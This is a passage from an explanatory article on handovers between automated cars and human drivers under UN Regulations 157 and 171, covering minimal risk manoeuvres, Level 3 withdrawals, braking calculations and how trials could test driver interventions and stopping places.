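Full automation removes the need for a prompt response, even if the car sometimes asks a remote assistant for advice, whereas supervised assistance (Level 2) makes that need constant. Under UN Regulation No. 171 (EUR-Lex), supervised systems support drivers without replacing them, so the driver always remains responsible for control. Volvo's supervising drivers crashed far more often than the drivers in the later track experiment who received a takeover request. A clear request with plenty of time to respond is probably safer than a failure that the driver must notice unaided. The case against Level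 3 therefore supports full automation much more strongly than it supports Level 2.

How much a car relies on a handover depends on what happens when nobody responds. If the car can always reach a safe place and stop, the driver's response is needed only to continue the journey, and the car is close to Level 4 on that road. If it cannot, the driver is still part of the safety system. Cars under Regulation No. 157 fall between these cases. They must keep handling traffic during the request, but a severe failure may leave them less capable, and they may stop in a dangerous place.

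#### Three companies pull back

Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped theirs from updated models in 2026. The main reasons were cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions. BMW's system, for example, worked only up to 60 km/h, so owners had to drive or supervise on a clear motorway.

None of these reasons for the retreats is a finding about how drivers respond. A safe product can still sell badly because it costs thousands of euros and works mainly in traffic jams. Concluding that handovers fail would require comparing the numbers of missed requests, automatic stops and crashes after a takeover with the number of handovers that went well.

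The handover may still partly explain the commercial problem. An owner who must be ready to respond within ten seconds cannot sleep or move to the back seat, which limits what the system is worth. The car also needs equipment that can cope if the owner does not respond. Regulation No. 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car driving faster than that needs side and rear sensors that can detect whether another lane is free. A manufacturer that wants to widen the operating conditions must therefore pay for a better fallback, and at some point it may prefer to spend the money on a car that does not need a driver.

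### When the backup is a stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre can still be dangerous, depending on where the car stops. The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. A car limited to 60 km/h need not be able to change lanes for this purpose, so it may have to stop in its own lane. This is tolerable in a dense traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are slow too, but it becomes more dangerous if the jam clears while the car is standing still with its hazard lights flashing.

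Consider a lorry approaching the stationary car at 80 km/h. If its driver reacts in 1.15 seconds, like the UN's model of a careful driver, and brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs

22.2 × 1.15 + 22.2²/(2 × 5) ≈ 75 metres

to stop. On a straight, empty road that is easy. But if a van in front of the lorry swerves aside at the last moment, the lorry driver faces the same situation as the participants in Volvo's experiments. The vehicle behind may also be under Level 2 control, as in the Autopilot crashes into stationary emergency vehicles.

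Regulators are still working out what a safe stop should involve. An SAE proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), argued that cars with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location. Four days later, another proposal recommended removing an explanation of how the two types would differ. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the UN's expert group had not fully explored those differences. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer could excuse a poor stopping place by saying that a driver should have responded.

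#### The driver who interrupts

A fallback protects people only while it is running, and under Regulation No. 157 the driver can end a minimal risk manoeuvre at any point by deactivating the system.

Suppose the car knows from its map that the lane is closed ahead, and sends the request 524 metres before the closure. The driver does not respond for ten seconds, so the car begins to brake at 4 m/s². Two seconds later, the driver looks up, takes hold of the wheel and so ends the automation. The car is now travelling at 101 km/h with 99 metres left. Had the driver done nothing, it would have stopped just in time. If the driver takes one second to start braking, the car needs 5.6 m/s² to stop before the closure. If it takes two seconds, it needs

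28.1²/(2 × 42.6) ≈ 9.3 m/s²,

which is more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for full braking. The driver passed the attentiveness check and responded to the request, yet turned a safe stop into a probable collision.

The regulation provides some protection against this. Automatic emergency braking must stay on after the handover and might reduce or prevent the impact. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the handover until the danger has passed, and it may suppress an input that would itself cause a collision. But in the example, the car is braking gently, there is no emergency until the driver takes over, and the driver's mistake is to do nothing for two seconds. A more cautious design would keep braking until the driver pressed a pedal or steered firmly, instead of ending the manoeuvre when the driver touched the wheel. The regulation allows the car to end the automation only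 in certain ways, so designers would have to check that such a delay was lawful.

Interventions like this could matter more than missed requests, because most drivers respond. Suppose a fleet makes a million takeover requests and drivers miss 5 per cent of them. If one in 10,000 of the resulting automatic stops leads to a crash, the missed requests cause 5 crashes. If one response in 10,000 also leads to a crash, the 950,000 responses cause 95. At these rates, persuading more drivers to respond would not prevent any crashes. The real rates are unknown, but in this example a manufacturer that counted only missed requests would overlook most of the harm.

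### Testing the driver and the fallback together

Approval tests check the minimal risk manoeuvre with a driver who does nothing and the override with a driver who acts on purpose. Trials also need to cover responses in between. Naive drivers should receive takeover requests while absorbed in another task, and in some runs testers should let the manoeuvre begin before the driver is likely to respond, for instance by simulating a severe failure. They can then see which drivers interrupt the manoeuvre, which control they use, and what happens in the next few seconds.

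To judge an intervention, testers need to know how the run would have ended without it. In a simulator, they can replay each run from the same moment with the driver's inputs removed. The driver made things worse if the original run ended in a collision and the replay ends in a safe stop, and rescued the car if the reverse happens. Counting both outcomes would show whether a design should make taking over easier or harder, which a success rate alone cannot show.

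Testing where an automated car chooses to stop requires different participants. Testers could put people who don't know the test's purpose in the vehicles behind and have the automated car stop round a bend, in a tunnel or just beyond a lorry that blocks the view. Some of these following drivers should be using Level 2 assistance. On a test track, an inflatable car can replace the stopped one.

The trial should continue after the car has stopped, because the regulation then requires the automation to switch off and stay off until the driver restarts the car. A driver who has just woken up in a live lane must decide whether to stay inside, get out or drive away. If the driver drives away, accelerating at 2 m/s², the car takes about 14 seconds to reach 100 km/h while faster traffic approaches from behind.
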